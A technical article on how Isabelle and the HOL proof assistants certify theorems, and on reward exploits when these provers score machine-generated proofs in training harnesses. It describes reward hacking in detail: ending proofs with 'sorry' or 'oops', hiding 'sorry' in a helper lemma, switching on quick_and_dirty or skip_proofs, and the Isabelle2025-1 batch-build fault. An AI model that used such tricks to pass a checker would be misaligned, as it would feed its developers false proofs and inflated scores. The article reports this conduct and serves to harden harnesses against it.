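# Reward exploits in Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants

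## How Isabelle and the HOL systems decide what counts as a theorem

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language and checking them against the rules of a logic. Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light are proof assistants with a common ancestry. Their users have verified the core of the seL4 operating system in Isabelle and floating-point algorithms at Intel in HOL Light. Isabelle and HOL Light were also used in Flyspeck, the project that checked Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres.

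These programs are now also used to check proof attempts by machine-learning systems without a human reader. Here, a reward exploit is an attempt that passes the check without doing the task. Whether an exploit is possible depends first on what the prover does when it accepts a theorem. In all three systems, this process goes back to the LCF approach, a design from the 1970s.

### An abstract type of theorems

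In 1972 Robin Milner wrote a proof checker at Stanford for Dana Scott's Logic for Computable Functions, or LCF. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* describes two problems with it. The program stored every proof as a data structure, so memory limited how long a proof could be, and users could not easily add to its fixed set of proof commands. Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and set out to fix both in a successor, Edinburgh LCF. The new program carried out the steps of a proof but kept only the theorem at the end.

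Without a stored proof, the system needs another way to distinguish a theorem from a formula that somebody has merely labeled as one. Milner's solution was a programming language, ML (for "meta language"), with support for abstract types. An abstract type hides how its values are represented and lets other code use them only through a fixed set of functions. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) gives the example of a dictionary, where outside code can insert, look up and delete entries but cannot directly access the tree that holds them. Milner made theorems an abstract type, `thm`, and implemented the logic's inference rules as the functions that return a `thm`. ML's type checker rejects any program that tries to create a `thm` in another way.

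The code that defines this type and its rules is the kernel. The rest, which is nearly all of the code in a modern system, can contain mistakes without producing a false theorem. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, compares this to an operating system in which only the kernel may perform unsafe operations. The drawback is that a skeptic has to trust the kernel, because the prover produces no certificate that someone else could check.

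### Two small derivations

HOL Light has the smallest kernel of the three, a single file written in OCaml, a descendant of ML. Debian's copy, *fusion.ml* (2012), is 671 lines long, including comments. It represents a theorem as a list of assumptions paired with a conclusion, under the constructor `Sequent`. The file's interface to the rest of the program declares this type only as `type thm` and does not mention `Sequent`.

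Suppose a user wants to combine two equations, *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*. Three function calls do it:

```
let th1 = ASSUME `a:num = b`;;
let th2 = ASSUME `b:num = c`;;
let th3 = TRANS th1 th2;;
```

`ASSUME` takes a formula *p* and returns the theorem *p* ⊢ *p*, which reads "assuming *p*, *p* holds". So `th1` is *a* = *b* ⊢ *a* = *b*, and `th2` is the same for *b* = *c*. The interesting call is `TRANS`. It takes the two theorems apart and checks that both conclusions are equations. Then it compares the right side of one with the left side of the other, ignoring the names of bound variables. Here both are *b*, so the function merges the two lists of assumptions and builds a new `Sequent`:

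*a* = *b*, *b* = *c* ⊢ *a* = *c*

Each of the three calls created one value of type `thm`, and no other line of code did.

If a programmer passes the theorems in the wrong order, as `TRANS th2 th1`, the function compares *c* with *a* and, because they differ, raises an exception instead of returning a theorem. A programmer might also try to skip the rules and apply `Sequent` directly to an empty list of assumptions and the conclusion *a* = *c*. That program does not compile, because `Sequent` is not accessible outside the kernel.

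In practice people rarely call such rules by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that split a goal into simpler subgoals. A tactic also returns a justification, a function that is supposed to turn theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. Tactics lie outside the kernel, and Paulson and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the justification will work. If the subgoals do not suffice to prove the goal, a call to a kernel rule fails when the system later runs the justification, and the user gets an error message instead of a theorem. Harrison makes the same point in *HOL Light* about a routine for real arithmetic that takes up several dozen pages of code, where a bug would lead to an exception. Harrison adds in a footnote that the bug could also produce a true theorem different from the one the user wanted. A simple comparison would catch this, but the kernel does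 not do that comparison by itself.

Isabelle's kernel works the same way. To prove that *A* implies *A*, a program first asks Isabelle to certify *A* as a well-formed proposition. `Thm.assume` then returns *A* ⊢ *A*, and `Thm.implies_intr` moves *A* from the assumptions into the conclusion, leaving ⊢ *A* ⟹ *A* with no assumptions. The *Primitive logic* chapter of Isabelle's implementation manual gives both functions alongside the formal rules they implement.

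The kernel interfaces also provide ways to create theorems other than the inference rules. HOL Light's kernel exports `new_axiom`, which turns a given formula into a theorem. HOL4's kernel interface, *Structure FinalThm*, has separate entries for axioms, theorems read back from disk, and oracles, which are functions that may create a theorem without an inference. Isabelle has axioms and oracles too. These all have legitimate uses. Every logic needs some axioms, for example. But because of them, a value of type `thm` shows only that the kernel's interface produced it, and a reader still has to find out which part of the interface did.

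### The family of systems

Mike Gordon, who had worked on Edinburgh LCF, wanted to verify hardware and found that higher-order logic, a typed logic whose variables may stand for functions and predicates as well as individual objects, suited the job. In 1986 he launched the HOL system, an LCF program reworked for this logic. In a change that matters for trust, HOL encouraged users to define new types and constants from existing ones, under rules meant to preserve consistency, whereas LCF users had introduced them by asserting axioms about them.

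A stable version, HOL88, followed around 1988. It is at the root of the family tree in the conference talk *HOL Light* (Harrison, 2009). HOL4 is the current descendant of the main line. HOL Light is John Harrison's cleaner rewrite, with ten primitive rules and three mathematical axioms. HOL4's kernel is larger and includes many rules that one could derive from others. In both systems a proof is ML code, which the user types or loads into an ordinary ML session.

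Lawrence Paulson began Isabelle as an LCF-style prover for Per Martin-Löf's constructive type theory, and it grew into a generic system. Its kernel implements a small logic, Isabelle/Pure, whose basic vocabulary is implication, "for all" and equality, and other logics are built on top of it. An LCF prover implements each rule of a logic such as set theory as an ML function, whereas Isabelle states the rule as a formula of Pure and combines it with other rules by matching their patterns. Isabelle/HOL is the version of higher-order logic built this way, and it is by far the most important logic in Isabelle. Its own basic axioms therefore enter the system as declared axioms, so a checker cannot simply reject every proof that uses an axiom.

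Few Isabelle users write ML for their proofs. They write in Isar, a structured language that Makarius Wenzel added in 1999, in which a proof can look something like a textbook argument. A short file shows the parts:

```
theory Small imports Main begin

lemma swap: "A ∧ B ⟶ B ∧ A"
  by blast

end
```

The file is a theory, the basic unit of Isabelle source, and it imports `Main`, the usual starting point for Isabelle/HOL. The `lemma` line states a goal. The word `by` runs a proof method, here an automatic search named `blast`, which must finish the goal. If it does, Isabelle stores the theorem in the theory under the name `swap`. Users don't have to trust the search itself, for the reason already given.

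Isabelle theory text can still contain ML code, which users write to define new proof methods. In the talk *Human-readable Proof Documents and Embedded Sublanguages in Isabelle/Isar*, Makarius Wenzel (2025) described Isabelle as an agglomeration of many languages for different purposes. This is convenient for people writing proofs, but it means that a program that accepts theory text from a language model may receive a "proof" containing much more than proof steps.

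### Interactive editing and batch builds

Larger projects group theories into sessions, sets of theories that Isabelle builds together. A file named ROOT defines each session, including its options and theories. *Theory Sessions*, in the Isabelle system manual, describes the file's format.

Isabelle can check this material in two ways. People writing proofs normally use the Prover IDE, an editor connected to a running prover. Isabelle checks the text in parallel while the user types and sends back results and error messages as they are ready. According to Paulson and colleagues, it never locks the source text, and responses may be immediate or take a long time if a proof tool is slow. If a proof in the middle of the file fails, work can continue on what comes after it, so the author can repair the proof later. Isabelle also has a server version of this system that another program can control.

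Isabelle can also check a session in a batch build. The command `isabelle build` processes the whole session without user interaction, then reports whether it succeeded. The editor and the batch build use the same kernel, but the editor can show the result of one command while a neighboring proof is still running, whereas the result of a finished build covers the whole session under the options in effect.

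HOL4 and HOL Light do not have this document model. Their users still work at a prompt that evaluates one ML expression after another.

AI systems already use the interactive route on a large scale. Traytel (2026), in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, connected Anthropic's model Claude to a live Isabelle process and asked it to formalize a recent theorem in financial mathematics. Finishing the proof took three weeks and more than 100,000 lines. The project used a trained model rather than training one, but it gives an idea of how much formal text AI can now write.

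### How Lean differs

Lean, a widely used proof assistant outside this family, rests on a type theory in which a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type. Lean's tactics build the term, and the kernel checks that it has the type given by the theorem's statement. Because Lean stores the term, an independent program can check it again. This second check is an advantage over an ordinary LCF prover, but it does not guarantee correctness. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced a false Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule on whole numbers. According to *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson 2026), the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker Nanoda also accepted it. Paulson, who is not neutral because he created Isabelle, treats the case as evidence against storing proofs, but he also concedes that Isabelle has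 had soundness bugs, and more of them than HOL4 or HOL Light.

### From a prover's answer to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

In a typical training cycle for theorem proving, a program called the harness gives the model a formal statement *s*, and the model returns text *y* as its proof. The harness puts *y* into a theory file under the statement, or feeds it to the prover command by command, and reads the prover's response. If the response looks like success, the reward *r*(*s*, *y*) is 1; otherwise it is 0. Training then adjusts the model to raise the average reward over many statements. Researchers can also use the same harness to score a finished model on a benchmark or to select successful attempts for further training.

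The designers want a different quantity, *v*(*s*, *y*), which is 1 if *y* really proves *s* from the accepted axioms and 0 if not. A reward exploit is an output for which *r* is 1 and *v* is 0. (The opposite error, a good proof that scores 0 because the prover ran out of time, wastes effort but doesn't teach the model anything false about what a proof is.) The definition doesn't depend on intent, since a model can find an exploit by accident and training will still reinforce it.

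Hard statements make this worse. If a model makes a thousand attempts at a statement it cannot yet prove, and one of them contains a trick that the harness accepts, only that attempt receives positive reward. If the trick works on other statements too, the model has found a way to get more reward than it would by proving theorems.

Isabelle's developers did not design it for users who would try to exploit it. In 2022, Paulson imagined a contractor who cuts corners on a "verified" operating system and hides the fact, perhaps by tampering with how the prover displays formulas. Paulson wrote that designing a prover against such a threat smacked of paranoia. Mark Adams, the author of a small prover named HOL Zero, had argued the opposite ten years earlier, in a mailing-list thread that Matthias Schmalz started. Adams expected that companies would one day outsource proofs and that commercial pressure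 would tempt some contractors to exploit weaknesses in the prover. Neither was discussing machine learning, but a training process that rewards accepted proofs creates much the same pressure, even if no person is dishonest, so Adams's view seems the better guide here.

### Four questions about an accepted proof

When a harness reports a success, there are four things to ask:

1. Did the kernel derive the theorem?
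2. Did the derivation rely on an oracle or an added axiom?
3. Did the harness read the prover's answer correctly?
4. Is the theorem the one that the task called for?

If the answer to the question about derivation is "no", the kernel's rules may be flawed, or program code may have bypassed the protection of the type `thm`. A more ordinary reason is that no theorem was created, because the proof failed or was still running when the harness checked. Adams thought in 2012 that the risk from the rules themselves was probably quite small, since people used these kernels so heavily. The other possibilities depend on what else the harness lets into the prover and how long it waits.

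Oracles and axioms need their own check because a result that relies on them can be worthless even when the kernel works perfectly. The simplest example is the Isabelle command `sorry`, which ends a proof by assuming the goal. Isabelle marks theorems that depend on an oracle, including later theorems that use them. Someone still has to look for the mark, and has to check for added axioms separately.

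The prover does not control how the harness interprets its output. A harness that searches the output for the word "error" and rewards any run where the word is absent will also reward a run that produces no output. Improving the kernel would not fix this, because the mistake happens after the kernel has finished or, in some cases, before it has started.

A model might also prove the wrong statement, either by proving an easier lemma with the right name or by changing a definition on which the statement depends. The prover will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, as it should. Schmalz gave an extreme example in which a user configures the parser to read "False" as "True" and so appears to have proved a contradiction. Paulson replied in the same thread that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a soundness bug in a prover, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, wrong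 axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. More automation does not reduce this problem. Nagashima (2026) argues in *ProofStudio* that users remain responsible for judging whether a formal statement captures what they meant.

A benchmark harness has the intended statement on file and can compare it with the theorem the prover stored, provided that both use the same definitions. When the model writes the statement itself, a person has to read it to check it. Traytel, who knows Isabelle very well, said he was "quite clueless" about financial mathematics and declined to discuss the mathematical side of what Claude had formalized.

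## Skipped and abandoned proofs

The Isabelle command `sorry` ends a proof without proving anything. Suppose a user types this in the Isabelle editor:

```
lemma bad: "(0::nat) = 1"
  sorry
```

Isabelle stores a theorem named `bad`, which later proofs can use like any other. Since 0 = 1 is false for natural numbers, those proofs can derive any statement from `bad`. The developers provide the command on purpose, as an ordinary working tool.

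The Isabelle reference manual gives the main purpose of `sorry` as "experimentation and top-down proof development". In top-down development an author writes the outline of an argument first and fills in the steps afterwards:

```
lemma even_square:
  fixes n :: nat
  assumes "even n"
  shows "4 dvd n * n"
proof -
  obtain k where "n = 2 * k" sorry
  have "n * n = 4 * (k * k)" sorry
  then show ?thesis by simp
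qed
```

The editor accepts this lemma as it stands. The author now knows that the last step follows from the one before it, and can go back and replace each `sorry` with a proof. Without `sorry`, an author would have to prove every small step before finding out whether the plan works.

### From `sorry` to a stored theorem

A short file of ML code implements the trick. Its author is Makarius Wenzel, who signs files and announcements as Makarius and changes to the source code as wenzelm. Makarius (2022), in *Pure/skip_proof.ML*, first registers an oracle:

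```
Thm.add_oracle (Binding.make ("skip_proof", \<^here>), I)
```

The registration takes a name and a function, here `skip_proof` and the identity function `I`, which returns its argument unchanged. Any proposition passed to it therefore becomes a theorem. Isabelle first checks only that the proposition is well formed, so `sorry` cannot turn a formula with a type error into a theorem.

The same file defines a tactic named `cheat_tac`, which applies the oracle to an open goal. Suppose the user has assumed *n* > 0 and wants to show *n* = 5. The tactic then works as follows:

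1. It collects the assumptions in force and puts them in front of the goal, which gives the proposition *n* > 0 ⟹ *n* = 5.
2. It passes this proposition to the oracle and gets back the theorem ⊢ *n* > 0 ⟹ *n* = 5.
3. It calls `Thm.assume` to obtain *n* > 0 ⊢ *n* > 0, and combines the two theorems into *n* > 0 ⊢ *n* = 5.
4. It uses the result to remove the goal.

Only step 2 lacks a proof. The other steps are ordinary kernel inferences, and any later steps that discharge the assumption or combine the result with other theorems are also sound. The command `sorry` runs `cheat_tac` on all remaining goals and then closes the proof in the usual way.

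The result is permanently marked with the name of the oracle, which a user can display with the command `thm_oracles`. The file also has a function, `report`, that flags a place in the source text with the words "Skipped proof" so that the editor can highlight it. A program that checks only for errors will not detect this flag, because it is not an error message.

### When Isabelle permits `sorry`

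A finished project should not contain fake proofs, so Isabelle restricts the command. An excerpt from 2013, in Isabelle's *clarified Skip_Proof.cheat_tac*, shows the test that `sorry` performs before it runs the tactic:

```
if int orelse ! quick_and_dirty then
```

The variable `int` is true when Isabelle runs the command interactively, as it does in the editor. The other condition is the option `quick_and_dirty`, which is off by default. ML's `orelse` means "or", so the command proceeds if either condition is true. Otherwise it stops with the error "Cheating requires quick_and_dirty mode!" A batch build is not interactive, so under the default options a single `sorry` makes it fail.

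The exception for interactive use dates from November 2001, when a change to Isabelle's source code (*skip_proof*, 2001) removed the need to switch on `quick_and_dirty` before using `sorry` interactively. At that time the oracle function itself also tested the option and refused to return a theorem if it was off. In the 2022 file the oracle is the identity function and has no such test, so the restriction now applies only to the command, and program code can bypass it by calling the oracle directly.

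Isabelle's own developers rely on the restriction. In 2011 Johannes Hölzl committed a theory that required users to activate `quick_and_dirty`, as a reminder that part of it was unfinished. In *Float*, Krauss (2011) objected that this broke the project's automatic tests, which ran without the option, "and rightfully so". When tests run without the option, a forgotten `sorry` makes them fail, so developers don't have to search for it.

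A harness can set `-o quick_and_dirty=false` on the command line so that `sorry` counts as an error. According to the Isabelle system manual, a session's ROOT file can also set options, either for the whole session or for one block of theories. A line in a theory can change `quick_and_dirty` for the text that follows. A model that can write the ROOT file, or arbitrary theory text before the proof, therefore controls whether `sorry` counts as an error.

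### Abandoning a proof with `oops`

Isabelle has another command for a proof that the author can't finish. `oops` abandons the attempt and returns to the level of the theory, however deep inside the proof it stands:

```
lemma bad: "(0::nat) = 1"
  oops
```

Isabelle checks that the statement is well formed, runs any proof steps before `oops`, and then discards the goal. This creates no theorem, so there is no oracle use to record. If a later proof refers to `bad`, Isabelle reports that the fact does not exist. Authors use `oops` to keep a failed attempt or a false conjecture in a file for readers.

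Because `oops` adds nothing to the theory, Isabelle permits it everywhere, including in a batch build with `quick_and_dirty` off. If a harness writes the line `lemma target: "..."` and inserts the model's answer below it, the answer `oops` produces a theory file that builds without errors but doesn't contain the theorem. An interactive harness can also wrongly accept `oops` if it checks only that no goal is open, since `oops` abandons the goal and leaves none open.

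The `notepad` command also lets users write a valid proof without adding a theorem to the theory. Florian Haftmann recommended it to Hölzl in the 2011 exchange as a way to prove things "without a trace in theory". A harness therefore needs to query Isabelle for the named theorem, regardless of how the proof text looks.

### Proofs that packages skip

`quick_and_dirty` does more than permit `sorry`. When a user defines a recursive function with the command `fun`, a package (the ML program behind the command) constructs the function from more basic notions and proves that it satisfies the user's equations. The `datatype` command likewise proves facts about each new type, for example that two different constructors never give the same value. These proofs go through the kernel like all others, and in a large project they take time.

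With `quick_and_dirty` on, some packages skip proofs. The mechanism goes back at least to March 2000, when the Isabelle change *added prove_goalw_cterm* introduced a version of a proof function that runs a package's real tactics if the option is off and `cheat_tac` if it is on. In a comment in *Pure/Isar/skip_proof.ML*, Wenzel warns that some packages "will OMIT SOME PROOFS".

This can make an honest proof look fake. Consider a function that returns 0 for every argument:

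```
fun const0 :: "'a ⇒ nat" where
  "const0 _ = 0"

lemma const0_same: "const0 5 = const0 7"
  by auto
```

The lemma is true and the proof is complete. `auto` uses the equation for `const0` to rewrite both sides to 0. A check for the `skip_proof` oracle finds nothing in the editor, but in a batch build with `quick_and_dirty` on, it reports that `const0_same` depends on `skip_proof`. In that build, the package skipped its own proofs when it defined the function, so the equation depends on the oracle, and so does the lemma.

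This is a false alarm, because the harness gives a reward of 0 even though the model proved the statement from the definitions it was given. It can easily happen when a benchmark file contains unfinished lemmas from its original author and the person running the experiment switches on `quick_and_dirty` so that the file will build. An oracle check can then reject valid proofs about functions and datatypes. The harness can't ignore `skip_proof` without also ignoring `sorry`, because both use the same oracle. It is better to leave the option off and remove the unfinished lemmas. If they have to stay, a theory can switch the option off around its definitions, so that the packages carry out their proofs there.

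When the option `skip_proofs` is on, Isabelle skips the proof of nearly every goal in the source text and accepts the statement as if the proof were `sorry`. The options file describes it as "skip over proofs (implicit 'sorry')", and it is off by default. People use it to load a long theory quickly when they want to work on its last few pages. Isabelle still runs the proof if the goal has placeholders to be filled in, because the proof then determines what the theorem says.

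Until March 2013, `skip_proofs` worked in a batch build only if `quick_and_dirty` was also on. Isabelle's *more ambitious Goal.skip_proofs* (2013) dropped that condition for the sake of the editor and extended the skipping to packages' internal proofs. The change also removed `quick_and_dirty` from a test session that had used both options. So a harness that ensures `quick_and_dirty` is off can still accept false statements if somebody has switched on `skip_proofs` to save time. A wrong proof such as `by simp` then passes, with no suspicious word in the text.

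### The Isabelle2025-1 failure

For about a month around the start of 2026, the then-current release of Isabelle accepted `sorry` in ordinary batch builds because of a change to how it prints results.

Isabelle can print the result of a command such as `definition` or `theorem`. In September 2021 Makarius, in *Configuration option "show_results"* (2021), announced a setting to turn this output off, since printing could slow down very large theories. The setting did not affect whether Isabelle accepts a proof. On 9 August 2025 Isabelle gained a system option, also named `show_results` and on by default. According to wenzelm (2025), in *explicit option "show_results" for persistent messages*, this option controls whether a batch build outputs its results. Isabelle2025-1 was going to let the editor show stored messages for theories processed by an earlier build, which required the build to produce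 those messages.

The build printed too many constants. Besides the ones the user had defined, it printed auxiliary constants that commands like `datatype` and `record` create by calling the same internal function as the `definition` command. On 28 August, wenzelm (2025) tried to suppress these auxiliary constants with two small edits in *clarified show_results to serve as guard for interactive mode*.

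One edit changed an "or" to an "and", so that Isabelle would print a result only if the command was interactive and `show_results` was on. This edit alone would have stopped batch builds from printing any results, because Isabelle ran their commands with the interactive flag set to false. The other edit therefore passed the value of `show_results` as the flag, instead of the fixed value `false`. Since the option was on by default, every top-level command in a batch build now ran as if a person had typed it into the editor.

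The printing presumably worked as intended, but `sorry` checks the same flag. Its test is `int orelse quick_and_dirty`, and because `int` was now true, even an explicit `-o quick_and_dirty=false` on the command line would not have blocked `sorry`.

According to Makarius, five release candidates followed between 7 October and 8 December 2025, and the final version of Isabelle2025-1 came out on 17 December. The fault could get through testing because a correct theory builds the same way whether or not Isabelle would have rejected a `sorry`. To detect the fault, a test has to contain a `sorry` and check that the build fails.

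On 19 January 2026 Makarius (2026), in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*, announced a replacement. The message attributes the problem to "a notable confusion of options for isabelle build" and explains how `show_results` caused it. Users who stayed with the old version could restore the proper behavior with a different option:

```
isabelle build -o show_results=false
```

This works because the option now supplies the interactive flag, so turning it off makes the flag false again. Makarius still recommended the new release. The previous replacement release of this kind was Isabelle2013-2. The message mentions no project that accepted a fake proof because of the fault. In a separate notice with the same title, Wenzel (2026) added that both versions use the same edition of the Archive of Formal Proofs, the main public collection of Isabelle theories.

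The kernel worked correctly throughout. The `skip_proof` oracle still created and marked the theorems, so `thm_oracles` would have shown every one. Only the "if" that guarded the oracle failed, because an edit elsewhere had changed the meaning of a variable it used.

Makarius concluded more broadly that "interactive mode" for commands is an odd historic option and should be removed. Makarius (2014), in *"isabelle tty" is superseded by "isabelle console"*, had already remarked that the mode "often causes the actual problems". The plan in January 2026 was to remove the mode together with `use_thy`, the old ML function for loading a theory. Five days before the replacement release, Makarius (2026), in *Thy_Info.use_thy_legacy removed*, reported deleting what was left of `use_thy` from the development version.

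The status of interactive mode itself is less clear. The final Isabelle2026 release was planned for 24 October 2026. The public notes on its release candidates, which run to 5 October, do not list the removal, but they mostly describe changes between candidates, so they might omit an earlier removal. Anyone who moves a harness to Isabelle2026 should test how it handles `sorry` instead of assuming that the old distinction has disappeared.

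### What a harness would have rewarded

The table compares four texts under four ways of running Isabelle. "Marked" means the theorem has the `skip_proof` mark. The Isabelle2025-1 column is for a batch build with default options.

| Text | Interactive mode | Normal batch build | Build with `quick_and_dirty` | Isabelle2025-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof | Accepted; theorem stored | Accepted; theorem stored | Accepted; theorem stored, sometimes marked because of package proofs | Accepted; theorem stored |
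| `sorry` | Accepted; theorem stored, marked | Rejected; build fails | Accepted; theorem stored, marked | Accepted; theorem stored, marked |
| `oops` | Accepted; no theorem | Accepted; no theorem | Accepted; no theorem | Accepted; no theorem |
| `sorry` in a helper lemma that the main proof uses | Accepted; both theorems stored, both marked | Rejected; build fails | Accepted; both theorems stored, both marked | Accepted; both theorems stored, both marked |

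A harness that runs `isabelle build` on the model's answer and checks only the exit status would have rewarded `sorry` under Isabelle2025-1 for every well-formed statement, including false ones. The same harness rejects `sorry` under a normal release, which may be why its author thought the exit status was enough. The new tool `isabelle process_theories` is a front end to the same build process, so a harness that used it probably had the same problem.

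The effect on a benchmark score is easy to calculate. If a model answers `sorry` on a share *s* of the problems and really solves a share *p* of the rest, the harness reports

*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*

A model that can prove 20% of the problems scores 20% if it never uses `sorry`, 60% if it uses `sorry` on half the problems, and 100% if it uses `sorry` on all of them.

Training would make this problem worse. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at hard statements and 1% of them end in `sorry`, which is plausible because people leave the word in unfinished theories, many of which the model may have read. Of the other 9,900 attempts, 2% succeed. A harness that accepts `sorry` would pass 198 real proofs and 100 fake ones. If the developers then train the model on these, about a third of the new examples will teach it to write `sorry`, and the share of fake proofs among its next attempts will probably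 be much higher. These numbers are invented, but the share would rise with other numbers too.

A helper lemma makes the exploit harder to see. The model can state a convenient falsehood as a lemma, end it with `sorry`, and then derive the target from it with a short, valid proof. A person who reads only the final proof finds nothing missing. The kernel's record does show the gap, because the helper's mark passes to the target. Searching the text for `sorry` would also catch this case, though such keyword filters have weaknesses.

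The exploit in the `oops` row is the more serious one for this harness because it does not depend on a faulty release. A harness that relied only on the exit status would have rewarded `oops` before December 2025, and would still do so after the upgrade to Isabelle2025-2. The harness can fix this by adding one line, in a file it controls, that looks up the theorem by name. This lookup does not catch `sorry`, which does leave a theorem under the right name, so the harness also has to inspect the theorem's oracle marks.

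Developers whose harnesses use Isabelle interactively had less reason to be surprised by Isabelle2025-1. `sorry` has worked in interactive mode without any special option since 2001, so they had to deal with it from the start if they wanted meaningful scores. The release mainly put at risk people who relied on the manual's description of batch builds. They can guard against this by building a theory that "proves" `False` with `sorry` before every training run, and stopping if the build succeeds.

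## Failed and unfinished proofs that Isabelle provisionally accepts

Isabelle can list a theorem whose proof failed or is still running, even if the author did not deliberately skip the proof with `sorry`. This happens because Isabelle spreads its work over several processor cores. A batch build detects failed and unfinished proofs before it reports success, but a harness that interacts with a live prover can easily miss them.

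### Why later text does not wait

Isabelle spends most of its time on proofs when it processes a theory, while definitions and statements are usually quick. Wenzel pointed out in *Parallel Proof Checking in Isabelle/Isar* (2009) that later text hardly ever needs more than the statement of an earlier theorem, so the proof only has to succeed at some point.

Suppose a theory contains two lemmas whose proofs take 60 and 50 seconds, and the second proof uses the first lemma. Isabelle reads both statements and starts each proof as a separate task. The second proof can use the first lemma's statement without waiting for the first proof to finish, so on two free cores Isabelle finishes after about 60 seconds instead of the 110 it would need to check the proofs in order.

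Isabelle2008 was the first official release to do this by default in batch builds, according to *System description* (Wenzel, 2014). In the 2009 measurements, the best of three test sessions ran three times as fast on four cores as with strictly sequential checking. Besides lemmas, such tasks can come from the command `inductive`, which defines a predicate by rules and needs some internal proofs to do so. Isabelle runs one of these proofs immediately, because its failure means that the user's definition is wrong, and defers the rest.

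The same technique lets someone using the editor continue past a slow or failed proof. Wenzel (2013), in *READ-EVAL-PRINT in Parallel and Asynchronous Proof-checking*, explains how Isabelle tags each message with the command that produced it, so that the editor can show it at the right place in the text even if it arrives late. An error therefore appears at the line that caused it, and the editor still shows the results of later commands.

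### One error in a false theorem

In September 2022 a user on the Isabelle community's Zulip chat asked whether a theorem counts as proved once Isabelle lists it in the output. The example in Weisberger (2022), in *qed succeeds in Isar proof with error*, is a "proof" that every natural number equals its successor. With small changes to the proof text, it reads:

```
theorem contradiction: "n = Suc n"
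proof (induct n)
  case 0
  show ?case by auto
next
  case (Suc n)
  then show ?case by auto
qed
```

The proof is by induction, so it has two parts. The base case asks for 0 = Suc 0, which is false, and `auto` fails. The other part assumes *n* = Suc *n* and has to show Suc *n* = Suc (Suc *n*). This does follow, by applying Suc to both sides, so `auto` succeeds. The editor then shows the following:

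| Place in the text | Result |
|---|---|
| `by auto` in the base case | Error |
| `by auto` in the other case | No error |
| `qed` | No error; prints `theorem ?n = Suc ?n` |
| `thm contradiction`, a query for the theorem | Prints the theorem |

Mathias Fleury replied that Isabelle has to be "optimistic" to work in parallel. When it reaches `qed`, it assumes the steps above have finished without errors. At that point every part of the goal has a proof attached, and `qed` only has to combine the parts.

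Weisberger found this "a little scary for larger proofs", where an error is easier to overlook, and wanted a setting that would keep such a theory from reaching other people. Lukas Stevens answered that `isabelle build` would fail on it.

Until somebody runs that build, later text can use the theorem:

```
lemma anything: "False"
  using contradiction[of 0] by simp
```

The first part of this second proof takes the case *n* = 0 of the theorem, which is 0 = Suc 0, and `simp` correctly reduces that to `False`. The only error is still in the base case of the earlier proof, possibly hundreds of lines further up, and a search of the text for `sorry` finds nothing.

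### Promises in the kernel

In the LCF approach only the kernel's rules can create a theorem, so Isabelle needs a rule that creates one before its proof exists. Wenzel added two rules to the kernel, "promise" and "fulfill". A theorem now has a set Π of promises alongside its list Γ of assumptions. If we leave out some conditions on types and background theories, the rules are as follows:

- **Promise:** for a closed statement *A* and a new label *a*, the kernel returns {*a* : *A*}; ∅ ⊢ *A*.
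- **Fulfill:** from Π₁; Γ ⊢ *B* and Π₂; ∅ ⊢ *A*, the kernel returns (Π₁ − {*a* : *A*}) ∪ Π₂; Γ ⊢ *B*.

The first rule makes *A* available at once, with a note that its proof is still to come. Other proofs can use *A*, and their results carry the same note. When the separate task delivers a proof, the kernel checks that it proves *A*, and the second rule then removes the note. If the task fails, the kernel raises the error when a program asks for the finished proof, a request Wenzel calls a join.

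This changes what a value of type `thm` means. In the original design, every such value was a proved theorem, but Wenzel concedes that in parallel Isabelle these values "may contain holes that might fail to be filled". He calls this a minor drawback because Isabelle registers every user-accessible theorem in its theory and joins these theorems at checkpoints while it loads theories. The guarantee therefore holds for a theory that has finished loading, but not for individual theorems in a theory that is still loading. Likewise, if a pending proof will use an oracle, the theorem's record of oracles is incomplete until the join.

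Promises also create a risk of circular reasoning, in which two proofs each rely on the promise of the other's theorem. Isabelle numbers promises in the order it creates them, and the proof that fulfills a promise may depend only on promises with lower numbers.

This did not rule out every circular proof. In *Circular reasoning via multithreading seems too easy*, Peter told Isabelle's developers in 2016 that a first, naive attempt to trick the system with multithreaded program code had worked immediately. Wenzel replied that there might be something wrong "at the very bottom", but that code of this kind would cause so many other problems that it was unlikely to become a working tool, and that existing tools had never run into the case. This argument gives little protection against a model in training that can put program code into a theory, because the model needs only one accepted proof,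 not a working tool.

### A proof that never finishes

Weisberger's theorem produced an error message, but Paulson has described a student's proof that produced none. The student had stated a false lemma, and its proof was stuck in a loop. Isabelle still accepted everything after the lemma.

Loops like this are easy to write by accident. The simplifier, the part of Isabelle behind `simp`, replaces the left side of an equation with the right side wherever it can. If a user gives it the equation *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + 1), it can turn *f*(0) into *f*(0 + 1), then *f*(0 + 1 + 1), and so on forever. Such a task never succeeds or fails, so the editor has no error to show. The only sign is the command's color, which in the 2013 editor was violet for running commands and pink for waiting ones.

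A batch build of the student's theory would have timed out, because the build has to wait for every proof to finish and this one never does. Without a time limit, the build would have run until somebody stopped it. The Isabelle system manual describes the limit, which applies to the whole session, under the options `timeout` and `timeout_scale`. Isabelle multiplies the two values to get the limit in seconds of real time, so a `timeout` of 300 with a scale of 2 allows ten minutes. The timer runs in a separate process from the prover, so a proof that loops or deadlocks cannot stop the timer.

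### Which interfaces wait for pending proofs

In a batch build, Isabelle starts all these proofs as tasks and then performs what Wenzel calls a global join over every theory in the session. In an older version of *Pure/goal.ML*, Isabelle registers each task in a central table, and when it shuts down it collects all the failures and raises them together. So if `isabelle build` exits successfully, every one of these proofs has finished, although under Isabelle2025-1 some might have finished with `sorry`. The same is true of `isabelle process_theories`, because it runs the regular build.

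The editor cannot make the author wait for the slowest proof to finish. When the author changes the text, Isabelle may cancel running tasks. A canceled task cannot resume, so Isabelle has to start it again. Otherwise, a later theorem could depend on a stored interruption instead of a proof. In a batch build, cancellation ends the whole process.

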